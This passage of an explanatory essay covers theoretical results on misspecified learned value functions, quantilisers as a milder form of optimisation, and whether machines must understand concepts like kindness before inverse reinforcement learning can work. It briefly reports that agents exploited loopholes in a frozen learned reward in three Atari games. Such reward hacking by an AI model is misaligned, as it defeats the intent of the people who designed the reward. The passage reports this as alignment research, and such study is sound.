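Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many outcomes, valued from 0 to 1, one wrongly valued outcome is enough for catastrophe if people regard no outcome as perfect. The railway machine would therefore pass a test that tolerates mistakes about a quarter of the outcomes. With ten switches there are 1,024 outcomes, so the test would have to rule out mistakes about even a tenth of a percent of them. If people regard some outcomes as perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic machine has to be wrong about all the perfect outcomes and at least one other.

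When outcomes vary continuously, some catastrophic value function passes the test, however small an error the test allows and however rarely it allows a larger one. The proof constructs such a function by adding a spike to the human value function at the worst outcome, so thin that the test would almost never sample it.

A third result covers machines whose objectives include everything people value but with different trade-offs. If the set of possibilities is bounded, some machine of this kind will choose an outcome worth only *η* to people, where *η* is the lowest value people place on any outcome in which more of one good thing would require less of another. A restaurant machine that optimizes for both customer satisfaction and the number of meals might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. As a numerical example, suppose people's values are 2*a* + *b*, the machine's objective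 is *a* + 2*b*, and *a* and *b* can add up to at most 10. People would choose 10 of *a*, worth 20 to them, but the machine chooses 10 of *b*, which is worth only 10 to them.

Better estimates do help in this last example. If people's weights were 1.1 and 1 and the machine had them the wrong way round, people would get 10 out of a possible 11. The theorem allows much larger disagreements about trade-offs. Cross and colleagues also stress that they have proved only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they describe the function with the spike as unnatural. Learned rewards have failed in practice, though. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a learned reward, programs found loopholes in three Atari games. But those failures were confined to games, and nobody has a good estimate of how often a reward learned from people would fail badly under strong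 optimisation.

One precaution is to optimise less. A quantiliser, which Cross and colleagues mention as a possible design, picks at random from some top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. In the railway with ten switches, suppose the machine overrates a single disastrous setting and ranks it first. A maximiser would choose that setting every time. A quantiliser using the top 10% would choose it about 1% of the time, which is still far too dangerous for a railway.

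### Whether a machine must understand kindness first

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a more basic objection in a 2022 column for *Quanta Magazine*. The Santa Fe Institute, where she is a professor, quotes her as writing that an essential first step is "to enable machines to grasp humanlike concepts in the first place". She thought kindness was much more complex and context-dependent than anything machines had successfully learned through IRL.

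This was a fair criticism of IRL as people have usually applied it to games. The program in the cooking study had 18 numbers describing positions, directions and onions, and no combination of them represents kindness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging whether an act is helpful requires estimating what the other person is trying to do and whether the act made it easier.

Language models have changed the situation since 2022. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that models trained to imitate human text seemed to have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean and could often use them in the right contexts, though they thought the models were still poor at combining concepts. Models have improved a great deal since then. Given a written description of a father letting his young daughter take his queen, a current model would almost certainly recognise that he is being kind, and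 could explain why the same move in a tournament would be a blunder. If Mitchell's first step is to have a working concept of kindness, current models have probably completed much of it, although fluent explanations are weaker evidence of this than consistent judgements in unfamiliar cases.

A machine can understand a value without acting on it. For example, a model can describe kindness accurately while its training rewards something else. Understanding kindness also isn't enough to know how much a particular player cares about being kind, though watching them play might show this.

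Researchers could combine the two sources of evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building the approximate knowledge in language models into more structured models of how people decide. A language model might also rate which of two rounds was kinder, supplying the thousands of comparisons that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues need from experts. IRL could then estimate how much weight each player gives to kindness. Researchers would have to check the ratings with people from the players' community. If the model learned about kindness mostly from another culture's writing, its ratings might miss the kindness of a cook who didn't make their partner ask.
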